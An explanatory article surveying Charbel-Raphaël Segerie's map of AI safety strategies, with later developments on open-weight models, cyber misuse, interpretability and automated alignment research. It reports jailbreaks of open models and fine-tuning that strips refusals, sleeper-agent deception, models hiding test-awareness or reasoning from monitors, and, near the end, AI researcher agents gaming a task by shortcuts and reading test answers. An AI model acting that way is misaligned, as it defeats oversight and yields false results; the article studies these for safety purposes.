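# Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's "AI Safety Strategies Landscape": a map of approaches to AI risk

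## What the map is and how it sorts strategies

*AI Safety Strategies Landscape* (2024) is a survey of ways to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), posted it on 9 May 2024 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers publicly debate AI safety. It is also the third chapter of the AI Safety Atlas, a free online textbook. The survey covers twelve strategies, from keeping dangerous models on a company's own servers to halting AI development, and Segerie sorts them by the risk they address. He describes many proposals briefly and links to fuller accounts, but does not rank them.

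### Why Segerie drew it

Segerie gave his reasons in a note at the start of the text. He had seen no major breakthrough in the previous year in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and he wanted to consolidate what he knew. He also thought that a large class of other strategies was important and neglected. In an early version titled *Solutions Landscape*, which survives as a machine-read episode of the podcast The Nonlinear Library, he added that he expected no future breakthroughs in alignment either, and that the field would have to work with the strategies it had. He asked readers to tell him if he was overconfident. In the forum text, he leaves out the forecast and asks readers about blind spots instead.

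Segerie was more optimistic about the other two kinds of risk, misuse and systemic risk, writing that "we already have a pretty good idea of what could be done." The body of the text roughly supports this for misuse, but not for systemic risk, where he begins by admitting that there are no clear solutions.

Segerie's background may explain the emphasis, since he had spent years on the weak points of technical fixes and had reason to look at other approaches. He had written a long attack on the usual arguments for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) and a catalogue of the problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. According to the textbook's 2024 funding request on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, he had by then also taught an accredited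 course on AI safety, the Turing Seminar, three times at two of France's *écoles normales supérieures*.

### The Atlas

The textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas* (2024), grew out of the seminar. Most AI safety courses at the time gave students links to blog posts and papers that varied in depth and used conflicting terms, and the authors wanted one continuous text. Markov Grey is the main author, and Segerie, Jeanne Salle and Charles Martinet are co-authors. Vincent Corruble of Sorbonne University and Fabien Roger, a safety researcher now at Anthropic, advised them. Segerie is the only author of the strategies chapter.

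The nine chapters cover capabilities, risks, strategies, governance, evaluations, specification (telling a system what we want), generalization (what goals it actually learns), scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and interpretability. The 2024 plan had ten chapters, the third titled "Solution landscape". The chapter now missing is agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is, though the strategies chapter still refers readers to it.

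The first money came from Ryan Kidd, who had a budget to give away through Manifund, and from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker whose support Kidd had thought relatively unlikely. When the team asked for more on Manifund in early 2025, it reported that over 400 students had used the material in six months. The largest group, about 250 a year, came from a series of boot camps called ML4Good, and about 100 a year came from the two French schools. CeSIA's *Impact* page lists later figures, mostly for 2025, of more than 1,000 students reached directly and a projected 7,300 independent readers a year. These are all the project's own figures, and it extrapolated the number of independent readers from web traffic.

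Readers rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7, according to the early 2025 request. The target was 4.5. By then, the team had applied its improved method of surveying the literature only to the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter. It put strategies among the four chapters it would rework first, even on the smallest budget it proposed.

### Two versions of one text

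The textbook chapter and the forum post share most of their sentences. The chapter's front page, *Strategies* (2024), gives 1 May 2024 as the date of the last update, but some of the text must be later, because it includes the California governor's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill on the liability of AI developers. The chapter also calls Jan Leike the "former" co-head of alignment at OpenAI, whereas Segerie introduced him in May as co-head. Other edits are corrections or changes of tone. For example, the forum post credits a well-known open letter to the Future of Humanity Institute, and the textbook corrects this to the Future of Life Institute.

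The structural changes matter more. The long middle part of the forum post has the headings "Alignment of AGI" and "Alignment of Super Intelligences", which became *AGI Safety* and *ASI Safety* in the textbook. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI roughly at human level across most tasks, and superintelligence (ASI) means AI far above that level. The forum post also has a separate branch for "transversal solutions", strategies that cut across several kinds of risk. The textbook drops this branch and puts the same three strategies under *Systemic Safety*, directly after the discussion of systemic risks, although the phrase "transversal solutions" still appears in the chapter's *Conclusion*.

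The merger makes the scheme look tidier, with three kinds of risk and three kinds of response, but the forum version is more accurate. Governance, safe organisations and a culture of safety are meant to help against terrorists and misaligned AI as well, but a reader of the textbook could think they only address unemployment and bias.

### The basic terms

Newcomers often confuse four terms that Segerie separates. *AI safety*, the broadest, covers how AI systems might be dangerous and what people can do to prevent or reduce the danger. *AI alignment* is the process and the goal of keeping a system's behaviour and decisions in harmony with the intentions, values and goals of its operators or designers. This definition excludes misuse and systemic risk, because a criminal could still use a perfectly obedient system to do harm.

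*AI control* means the mechanisms that restrain a system if it acts against human interests, such as physical or virtual barriers, monitoring or an off switch. Alignment aims to stop the system's preferences from diverging from ours, while control deals with the consequences if they do. A controlled system may still want to escape, but an aligned one would stay even if nothing restrained it.

Finally, the forum version defines *AI ethics* as the study of the moral principles that should guide the development and use of AI. Its topics include bias, transparency, accountability and privacy. The textbook's *Definitions* page instead lists the rights of AI systems, social upheaval, and the moral frameworks for dealing with both. Segerie mostly sets ethics aside in both versions.

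The risks fall into three classes, which Segerie takes over from the previous chapter of the Atlas. *Misuse* is harm by people who use AI for bad ends; his examples run from fake videos to engineered pandemics. *Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers or operators did not intend. One of his cases is Cicero, a program for the board game Diplomacy, which lied to other players although its designers meant it not to. *Systemic risk* is harm that arises from AI's interaction with society, with no single bad user or faulty system behind it, as when automation speeds up economic growth until it exhausts resources. (Segerie often calls the second class simply "alignment", so that the disease has the name of the cure.)

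### The whole scheme

| Branch | Entry | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Monitored APIs | Customers reach high-risk models only through the developer's servers, under watch |
| Misuse | Defense acceleration (d/acc) | Technologies that help defenders advance faster than those that help attackers |
| Misuse | Addressing risks from current AIs | Laws and norms against harmful uses of models already in circulation |
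| Alignment: AGI | Solving the alignment problem | Research on making systems pursue intended goals |
| Alignment: AGI | AI control | Restraints that hold even if the system's goals are bad |
| Alignment: AGI | Transparent thoughts | Systems that do their reasoning in readable English |
| Alignment: ASI | Automating alignment research | AI systems that do the research themselves |
| Alignment: ASI | Safe-by-design systems | New kinds of AI on well-understood foundations |
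| Alignment: ASI | World coordination | Agreement to hold off on models with extreme risks |
| Systemic risks (considerations only) | Exacerbated biases | Better data and further training |
| Systemic risks (considerations only) | Value lock-in | No concentration of advanced AI in a few hands |
| Systemic risks (considerations only) | Mental health concerns | Support and retraining for displaced workers |
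| Systemic risks (considerations only) | Societal alignment | A price on side effects, such as a carbon tax |
| Systemic risks (considerations only) | Disempowerment | Tools that support people instead of replacing them |
| Cross-cutting | AI governance | Better incentives, regulation, human oversight |
| Cross-cutting | Organizational safety | Layered safeguards and risk management inside companies |
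| Cross-cutting | Safety culture | Shared norms that make people take safeguards seriously |

Segerie labels the strategies with letters, starting again from A in each branch. "Strategy A" can therefore mean monitored APIs, alignment research or governance, so it is safer to refer to strategies by title.

### Three cases that strain the sorting

Segerie defines control by contrast with alignment, yet lists it on the forum as a strategy for the "Alignment of AGI". Control still belongs in that group, because the map sorts strategies by the risk they address, and control addresses the risk that a system has bad goals. Only the heading was wrong, and the textbook corrects it to "AGI Safety". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also groups alignment and control together, as two lines of defence against misalignment: methods that help to build an aligned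 model, and measures such as monitoring and access control that limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) even treats control as part of alignment, classing training and design as "forward" alignment, and monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls as "backward" alignment.

The border with misuse is still hard to draw, though. A monitored API and a control protocol can use much the same tools, such as restricted access, logs, and software that flags suspicious activity. The developer uses them to watch customers in one case and the model in the other. Good server security serves both purposes, because it makes it harder for a thief to steal the model or for the model to copy itself elsewhere. So one safeguard can belong to two branches without being on the list of cross-cutting strategies.

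Segerie's placement of world coordination is harder to defend. He puts it under the alignment of superintelligence but treats governance as cross-cutting, although both include versions of the same policy. His governance tools include temporary halts on the development of high-risk AI, and under world coordination he discusses an agreement not to build models with extreme risks, up to and including a complete shutdown. Such an agreement would also prevent misuse, since nobody can misuse a pathogen-designing model that was never built, so the map's own sorting rule makes coordination cross-cutting. In favor of Segerie's placement, his argument for coordination is based on the chance that superintelligence goes catastrophically wrong. The topic also follows from the safe-by-design proposals just before it, which need international cooperation because they ask developers to accept a high alignment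 tax (the extra cost, delay or lost performance that alignment brings). But the policy's effects still extend beyond superintelligence, and readers looking for the case for a pause have to read two branches.

Segerie classes bias as systemic, but the remedies he offers are filtering the training data, diversifying it, and tuning the model on instructions. A developer does all of these to one system, and they treat bias as a fault in that system. The Atlas's front page describes misalignment as AI systems "failing in unintended ways", and a model that picks up a prejudice from its data fits that description well. Bias can also be systemic, because if thousands of employers rely on the same model, a small bias in it affects the whole labour market. Segerie observes that bias can enter at every stage from data collection to deployment, which supports a mixed classification more than a purely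 systemic one. Under the forum's definitions, bias is also, oddly, both a topic of ethics, which Segerie mostly leaves out, and the first systemic risk he discusses. The textbook's new definition of ethics removes this overlap.

The scheme still works, but it sorts strategies by three different rules. It sorts them first by the kind of risk, then sorts alignment strategies by the power of the system, and sorts whatever is left by breadth. Segerie writes that a risk framework beyond criticism is extremely hard to produce.

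### A field without a common yardstick

He gives a long list of reasons why AI safety is difficult, and most of them come down to three.

Researchers share no paradigm. They disagree about the core problems and about what to fear. Some expect an AI takeover, while others expect a slow loss of control. Some no longer support arguments of their own that once seemed solid. For example, Alex Turner, the lead author of a mathematical result on why many goals would lead an AI to seek power, now considers the theorem a poor way to think about the problem.

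The systems are also opaque. Developers train a neural network without knowing what algorithm it learns, and Segerie saw little sign that interpretability could break one down into separate, intelligible parts. As a result, models can have faults that nobody thought to look for. His example is the "glitch token" SolidGoldMagikarp. A program called a tokenizer splits text into chunks, or tokens, before a language model reads it. SolidGoldMagikarp was in the data used to build the tokenizer's list of tokens but not in the data used to train the model, and GPT behaved erratically when a prompt contained it.

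Finally, progress in safety is hard to measure. Checking whether a model is truthful is much harder than timing how fast it answers. RLHF, for example, made ChatGPT more useful and better behaved, but Segerie notes that researchers still dispute whether it has improved safety overall, because good surface behavior may make a deceptive system harder to detect.

Segerie concludes from the first of these difficulties that alignment research is a mix of agendas "that need more unity". He adds that some researchers' agendas seem hopeless to others. (CeSIA's textbook version softens "hopeless" to "scarcely useful" and keeps the call for unity.) In the only comment on the forum post, a reader posting as alex disagrees, arguing that a spread of agendas is the best approach for now because the risks are so uncertain and opinions conflict so much. If it becomes clear which work is urgent, alex argues,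 people will already be doing some of it. The commenter also sees value in a shallow look at many approaches, even those that fail, for the same reason that science suffers when negative results aren't published.

The reader has the stronger argument about methods, and the rest of the map supports it. Segerie recommends the "Swiss cheese" model from risk management, in which several imperfect layers of protection cover one another's holes, and a field with a single agenda would have only one layer.

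But using a variety of safeguards protects only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three safeguards fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand times. If one cause defeats all three, they fail together one time in ten, and the second and third add nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven alignment techniques across seven ways they can fail, to see how far the failures overlap. Such a comparison requires researchers with rival agendas to agree on a list of failures and a way to test for them. That agreement is worth seeking, and no one would have to give up an agenda to reach it.

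## Strategies against misuse, systemic risks and several risks at once

Segerie's two main strategies against misuse start from opposite assumptions. A monitored API keeps a dangerous model under the control of a few people. Supporters of defense acceleration assume that many people will eventually have such models, so they want to prepare for the attacks.

### Monitored APIs

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's program send a request to a model on a company's servers and receive the answer. The customer never gets the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model independently. The company can therefore refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model.

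The first step is for developers to test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill in biological research or cyberattacks, or the ability to copy itself and survive without human help. They would then place strict access controls on models that have these capabilities, which Segerie compares to firearms regulation. He would keep such capabilities out of general-purpose models by filtering the training data or, more speculatively, by making a trained model unlearn them.

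Next, the company checks who its customers are, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Segerie wants AI companies to ask for an identity card and run a background check before providing any service. The company then monitors use of the model with software that flags unusual activity. It also employs a red team, staff who play the attacker, to test whether a malicious user could collect enough dangerous advice without getting caught. Finally, it has to protect the model's weights, because a thief who copies them escapes every other check. Segerie considers most of these measures straightforward, but warns that keeping a model from a hostile state could take extraordinary effort.

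AI companies now normally check who users are before giving them access to the strongest hacking abilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) that Anthropic has since given more vetted security teams access with reduced safeguards. Segerie values identity checks mainly for tracing criminals, but here they also allow a company to relax its rules for people who have a good reason to need more access.

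Segerie argues that training a powerful model to refuse harmful requests does not make it safe to give away, because users can easily remove the refusals. He reports that extra training on a few toxic examples, costing a few hundred euros, was enough to defeat every safety barrier on the open models of 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute adds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that monitoring and banning users both require control over access, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights.

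The safeguards of newer open models have not been much harder to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models. The team works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so it has an interest in the comparison, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two other Chinese open-weight models.

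### A lead of a few months

Even careful checks on a company's customers achieve little if those customers can download an equally capable model elsewhere, so the strategy depends on how long closed models stay more capable than downloadable ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of test scores to find when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, on its page *Open-weight models*, lists average lags of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the overall gap has changed little in a year.

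The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), written for Epoch. The best open-weight model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on their index, between closed models from March (157) and April (162). Mantell and Stewart caution in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Timing may also explain part of the difference from Raschka's figure, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out almost three weeks after Epoch's comparison.

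AISI tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2. On short tasks, it matched closed models released four months before it. On simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model almost seven months older. Open-weight models released during most of 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months.

These figures may understate the lead. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune models to tests they can see. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

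Even on the longer estimates, a monitored API delays the spread of a dangerous ability by less than a year. AISI describes this delay as preparation time, which is useful if defenders use it, but how much they can do depends on the danger. A software company can often repair a flaw in weeks, while Covid vaccines took most of a year even in the rush of 2020. The strategy therefore fits cyberattacks better than engineered pandemics, although Segerie recommends it for both.

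He also suggests a middle course between closed and open release, in which a developer shares a model in stages and checks the risks at each stage. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3. It judged the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Then it published them. Fasano and colleagues' findings a month later suggest that two weeks was not enough.

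### Defense acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defense acceleration, or d/acc, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wanted people to speed up technology selectively, favouring protective technologies over harmful ones. The "d" also stands for decentralization and democracy, because Buterin distrusted plans that would put AI under the control of a few. Segerie likens the approach to vaccinating society, or to giving everyone a strong lock for the front door.

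It works only if defense is affordable compared with attack, a relation known as the offense-defense balance. In biology the balance looks unfavorable to defense. The *Misuse Risks* section of the Atlas chapter on risks puts the cost of developing a new virus at around $100,000 and the cost of a vaccine against it at over $1 billion, more than 10,000 times as much. But vaccines are among the most expensive defenses. Segerie's example, using AI to find and close gaps in the supply chain for bioweapons, would presumably cost far less.

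In software, defenders have an advantage in theory because nobody can break into a flawless system, but in practice many organisations neglect basic security, and an attacker needs only one weakness. Publishing source code has often helped defenders, since more people can find and repair its flaws. Segerie doubted that this carries over to the most capable AI models, because some of the dangers they create cannot be patched. He thought openness had done clearly more good than harm up to 2024, but he wanted more research on its benefits and harms before anyone released a dangerous model, since no one can take a release back.

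One of Segerie's proposals was to have AI models search the world's open-source code for security flaws before criminals do. Anthropic has since tried this on a large scale. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complex attacks on its own, to look for flaws in critical software. About six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reported that the company and around 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. By October the count of verified flaws of all kinds had reached at least 129,000, according to The Hacker News.

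Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects, which the security company VulnCheck reviewed in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Of 37,966 findings, 217 were marked as fixed, about 0.6%. Since September, the ledger had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products, so the count leaves out a good deal.

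Anthropic had itself written in May that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws was now the bottleneck. This matters for d/acc because a flaw that defenders have found but not repaired is still open to attack, and even a repair can help attackers for a while. Open-source developers often publish a fix before it reaches users, and anyone who studies the fix can work out what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could do this for six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Repair, including getting fixes to users, is therefore the defensive technology that most needs accelerating, but Segerie mentions only the search for flaws in his software example.

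Some writers think the danger is exaggerated. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He had expected existing trouble to accelerate, with more incidents but no sudden jump. A wave of critical vulnerabilities and reported hacks then followed in October. Lambert largely stands by his view, but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He first made this judgement little more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which is very early to conclude that criminals can do little with it.

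### Harms from models already in circulation

Neither strategy does much about fake sexual images. The models that produce them are small, widely available and not dangerous enough for anyone to restrict access to them. Segerie also sees no technical defense. People can add invisible noise to their photos to confuse an AI model, but attackers have beaten every such defense so far. He relies mainly on laws that penalize making and sharing these images and require platforms to remove them. He also lists watermarks, public education and research into detection. Watermarks help more against political fakes, since a victim of fake sexual images suffers even when everyone knows they are false.

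The European Union now has such a law. The European Commission (2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that its ban on apps that undress people in photos took effect in December. The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, supports Segerie's view that legislators can act on present harms without waiting for a technical solution. However, his main proposal was to punish people who use a model for clearly bad purposes, whereas the EU has banned a type of product. A product ban is easier to enforce, since an app needs a name, an app store and usually a way to take payments. It will do less about someone who runs an open image model at home, and for that case Europe still needs the penalties for individuals that Segerie proposed. It is too early to know how well the ban works.

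Legislators moved faster on the ban than on more contested matters. The amendment that introduced it also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

### The five systemic problems

Segerie offers only considerations for systemic risks, and some are much easier to act on than others. For bias, he suggests established techniques for improving the data and the training. For the mental health of people who lose their jobs to automation, he suggests retraining, support services and research. He proposes a carbon tax for what he calls societal alignment, meaning that an AI-driven economy should not use up the planet's resources. The tax is the most precise of these proposals, but it is hardly an AI policy, because it would make emissions more expensive for data centres and cement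 works alike. It also would not address the use of water or minerals.

In value lock-in, a dictator or another small group uses AI to make its rule permanent. To prevent this, Segerie wants to keep advanced AI from concentrating in a few hands, develop it openly, and spread the benefits, perhaps through an international organisation, but he does not say how to bring this about.

Segerie says little about disempowerment, the gradual loss of human say over decisions, beyond calling for debate about how far automation should go. He also asks developers to build systems that support people instead of replacing them, but the same tool often does both. For example, a program that lets one translator do the work of five supports that translator and replaces the other four.

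### Governance, organisational safety and safety culture

Segerie's three cross-cutting strategies concern governments, companies and the people who work in them. He says governance should gain time for safety work and get as many developers as possible to adopt the results. Many of the measures he lists concern incentives. Labs could agree to share the profits of AGI, so that each would have less to lose if another won the race. They could also organise as non-profits. States could move the riskiest development into one secure facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Segerie credits this idea to Yoshua Bengio and others and describes it as very far from consensus. He also lists temporary halts, limits on copying powerful systems, and human supervision of critical decisions.

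He also wants developers to have clear legal responsibility when their systems fail or people misuse them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). That would cover an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's server without being told to, but it does not clearly cover misuse, such as when a model does exactly what a criminal asks.

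The missing half, liability for misuse, is harder to write. A court would have to decide how far a developer is responsible for someone else's crime, and open-weight developers would be the most difficult case because they cannot see or stop what users do. Full liability for misuse would come close to a ban on open release. No company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so liability of either kind deters least when the potential harm is greatest. The draft therefore also includes government evaluators inside AI companies and a power to block dangerous models. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which is more than twice Epoch's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity.

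Good rules do not prevent every accident, so Segerie also considers how companies should be run. He recommends outside red teams such as METR, a non-profit that evaluated GPT-4 for OpenAI. He also wants companies to have an internal audit team like a bank's, a chief risk officer who takes part in key decisions, and plans for handling incidents. These precautions should begin before training, because something can go wrong before a model is released.

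Safety culture makes people take these measures seriously. Segerie argues that companies that don't care about safety find ways to satisfy an auditor without becoming safer. His example of a strong safety culture is aerospace, where nobody may build an aircraft in a garage and sell tickets. To build such a culture in AI, he suggests open letters, courses for future engineers, training inside companies, and a body that would assess AI risks as the IPCC assesses climate change. He also claims that safety made aviation more attractive and increased sales. AI companies can't count on the same benefit, because a plane crash harms the airline's own customers, while the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have dealt with the company that built the model.

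### Layers with a common weakness

In Segerie's "Swiss cheese" model, weaknesses shared between layers can matter even when they are rare. In the earlier invented example, three safeguards each miss 10% of threats and, if they fail independently, together let through 0.1%. If a common cause defeats all three in 5% of cases, and they work independently in the other 95%, the share that gets through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is roughly fifty times as much.

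| Safeguards, each missing 10% | Cases in which a common cause defeats all | Threats that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 0.1% |
| Three | 5% | 5.1% |
| Four | 5% | 5.0% |
| Three | 1% | 1.1% |

Adding a fourth layer barely reduces the failures, while cutting the common cause from 5% to 1% removes almost four fifths of them. Theft of the weights is a common cause of failure for monitored APIs, because identity checks, monitoring and refusals all depend on the model staying on the company's servers. This is a reason to spend more on protecting the weights than on another filter. It is also a reason to combine monitored APIs with d/acc, which Segerie introduces as a different paradigm, because repairs to a browser, for example, remain in place even if someone steals the model.

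### Central control and shared power

The strategies also conflict with one another. Monitored APIs leave dangerous models with a few companies, and a single secure facility would leave them with one institution, but Segerie's remedy for value lock-in is to spread advanced AI widely. He imagines a world twenty years from now in which every company depends on one firm's API and is exposed to its breakdowns and its model's political opinions. He calls the conflict a trade-off but doesn't resolve it.

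Holding the weights and deciding who may use them can be separate roles. Anthropic currently does both for Mythos, and it chose which defenders got a head start. An international body could instead set the rules of access and share out the profits, while the weights stayed in one well-guarded place. That would fit both Segerie's secure facility and the organisation he mentions under lock-in. But keeping the weights in one place would also mean that a government that seized the facility would get everything at once.

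Open release has limits as a remedy too. If the public gets each model three to seven months late, the leading companies still have the best model and most of the computing power to run it. Open weights protect people from depending on a single supplier, but they offer less protection against a group that uses a newer model to take power. Segerie's main reason for caution about open release is that it is irreversible. Lock-in is too, so irreversibility alone is not enough to choose between the two risks.

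## Strategies for alignment, from research to a pause

The other six strategies on Segerie's map deal with misalignment. Three are for systems at about human level, and three are for superintelligence. He expects today's methods to fail on superintelligence and considers not building it.

### What a solution would have to do

Segerie starts with four requirements that most researchers would accept, although he warns that nobody knows what a solution should look like. A solution has to scale, meaning it keeps working as the system becomes more capable. It has to be robust to new situations and deliberate attacks. Its alignment tax has to be low, or developers won't accept it. Finally, it has to be feasible with existing or foreseeable technology. NASA grades the maturity of technology from 1, a basic principle, to 9, equipment that has worked on real missions. CeSIA places most of the chapter's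 solutions very low on this scale.

None of the six strategies clearly meets all four requirements. Segerie writes that control probably won't scale and that the safe-by-design proposals have a high alignment tax. These shortcomings matter less if developers combine several techniques, which the forum version allows.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that is very pessimistic about AI, adds two disputed requirements. One is that developers could safely use an aligned AGI for a "pivotal act", a step that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. The usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. MIRI argues that one careful lab doesn't make the world safe if a careless one builds AGI soon afterwards. Some critics prefer a series of smaller steps, and others think that even intending such an act is dangerous. A pivotal act would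 also give one lab the kind of power that Segerie worries about when he discusses value lock-in.

The other is the strawberry problem, which is to get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells requires great ability, making strawberries rather than something else shows that people can direct the system, and stopping afterwards shows that it doesn't pursue further aims. Alex Turner objects that this standard is too demanding. Developers may only need an AI that does many useful tasks well, which doesn't require the ability to pursue one odd goal perfectly.

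Segerie also rejects several "naive" strategies, including iterative improvement, in which developers release a system, find its faults and correct them in the next one. He argues that a system could cross a threshold and suddenly become unmanageable. For example, a model that could persuade almost anyone of anything would be dangerous to its own developers during training. Developers also can't correct faults if capabilities grow too fast for another attempt, or if the system hides those faults. But Segerie accepts that experiments on current systems help, and companies learn from their failures. His objection applies only to failures that go unnoticed or that nobody survives, so "naive" is too harsh for the method in general.

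### Three strategies for human-level AI

The first AGI strategy is to fund more alignment research and hold back capabilities work if safety falls too far behind. The research would cover the topics of the Atlas's later chapters, from specification to interpretability, and develop better theories of agency and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down). Segerie considers current training methods fragile, citing the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues built deceptive behaviour into models and found that standard safety training did not remove it.

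Segerie hoped that "perfect" interpretability would help with many of these goals. Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to explain neural networks completely by identifying their parts and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December 2026 that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is working better. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Segerie was therefore right to doubt that researchers would soon explain a network completely. But he also wrote that methods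 for auditing a model's internals were inaccessible, and rough versions now exist.

The second strategy, AI control, relies on restraining AI systems rather than giving them good goals. Segerie thinks it could make AI systems useful even if nobody can tell whether they are aligned, as long as they are not far more capable than humans.

The third strategy, transparent thoughts, depends on the hypothesis that a language model cannot work out a dangerous plan in a single pass through its network. A model makes one pass for each token of text it produces, so it would have to write down the plan's intermediate steps, where a monitor could read them. Segerie would therefore train models to spell out every step in English. He warns that the written reasoning may not match the real process, and that a model could learn steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking text.

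Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found cases in which it had internally identified a situation as a test but did not mention this in its answer. A monitor that only read the answer would have missed it. Their method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trains one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The reconstruction works only if the words carry information about the activity. The descriptions can still be wrong, because nothing in the training directly rewards faithfulness.

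The problem may grow as models improve. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Transparent thoughts therefore seem to work best in less capable models, where they are least needed.

### Automating alignment research

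For superintelligence, Segerie begins with a plan to let AI find the solution. OpenAI announced it in 2023 under the name Superalignment. As CeSIA puts it, this is "not a plan but a meta plan", and it has three steps:

1. Train AI systems on human feedback, to get assistants that follow instructions.
2. Train AI systems to help people evaluate work that is too difficult to judge unaided.
3. Train AI systems to do alignment research, while human researchers review the results.

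OpenAI's central assumption was that a safe automated researcher, slightly better than humans at science, is easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. If so, people only have to build that researcher themselves.

Segerie's main complaint is that OpenAI left out too much, such as how to get honest work from an automated researcher that might be deceptive. Redwood Research, a non-profit, worked out much of this a year later under the name of AI control. Reviewing the results is also hard, because the automated researcher might produce a thousand alignment plans, and checking even one is difficult, though usually easier than inventing it. People would therefore need the AI helpers from the second step, but if developers train the helpers and the researcher in similar ways, both may miss the same mistake.

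Segerie still thought a public plan was better than none. He suggested adding "cyborgism", in which trained people steer models that only predict text and have no goals of their own. Developers have mostly moved towards agents that work alone instead.

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power but never delivered, according to unnamed sources cited in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Quartz relates that one source told Fortune OpenAI never settled whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, days after Segerie published the map, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). The team's end is little evidence of whether its method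 works, but it shows how easily a company can drop a safety plan that competes with its products for computing power.

Anthropic has since tried the third step on a small scale. Its researchers chose a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as humans might have to teach a superintelligence. They scored the student on a scale from 0, if it did no better than its teacher, to 1, if it reached its full ability. Two human researchers achieved a score of 0.23 after seven days. Anthropic reported that nine copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

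*Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, from Blockchain.News, reports that one copy skipped the learning by telling the student to pick the most common answer in mathematics problems. Another found a way to read the answers from the tests. Anthropic disqualified both entries. The successful method came from experiments on two small models, and the gains disappeared in production, according to The Decoder.

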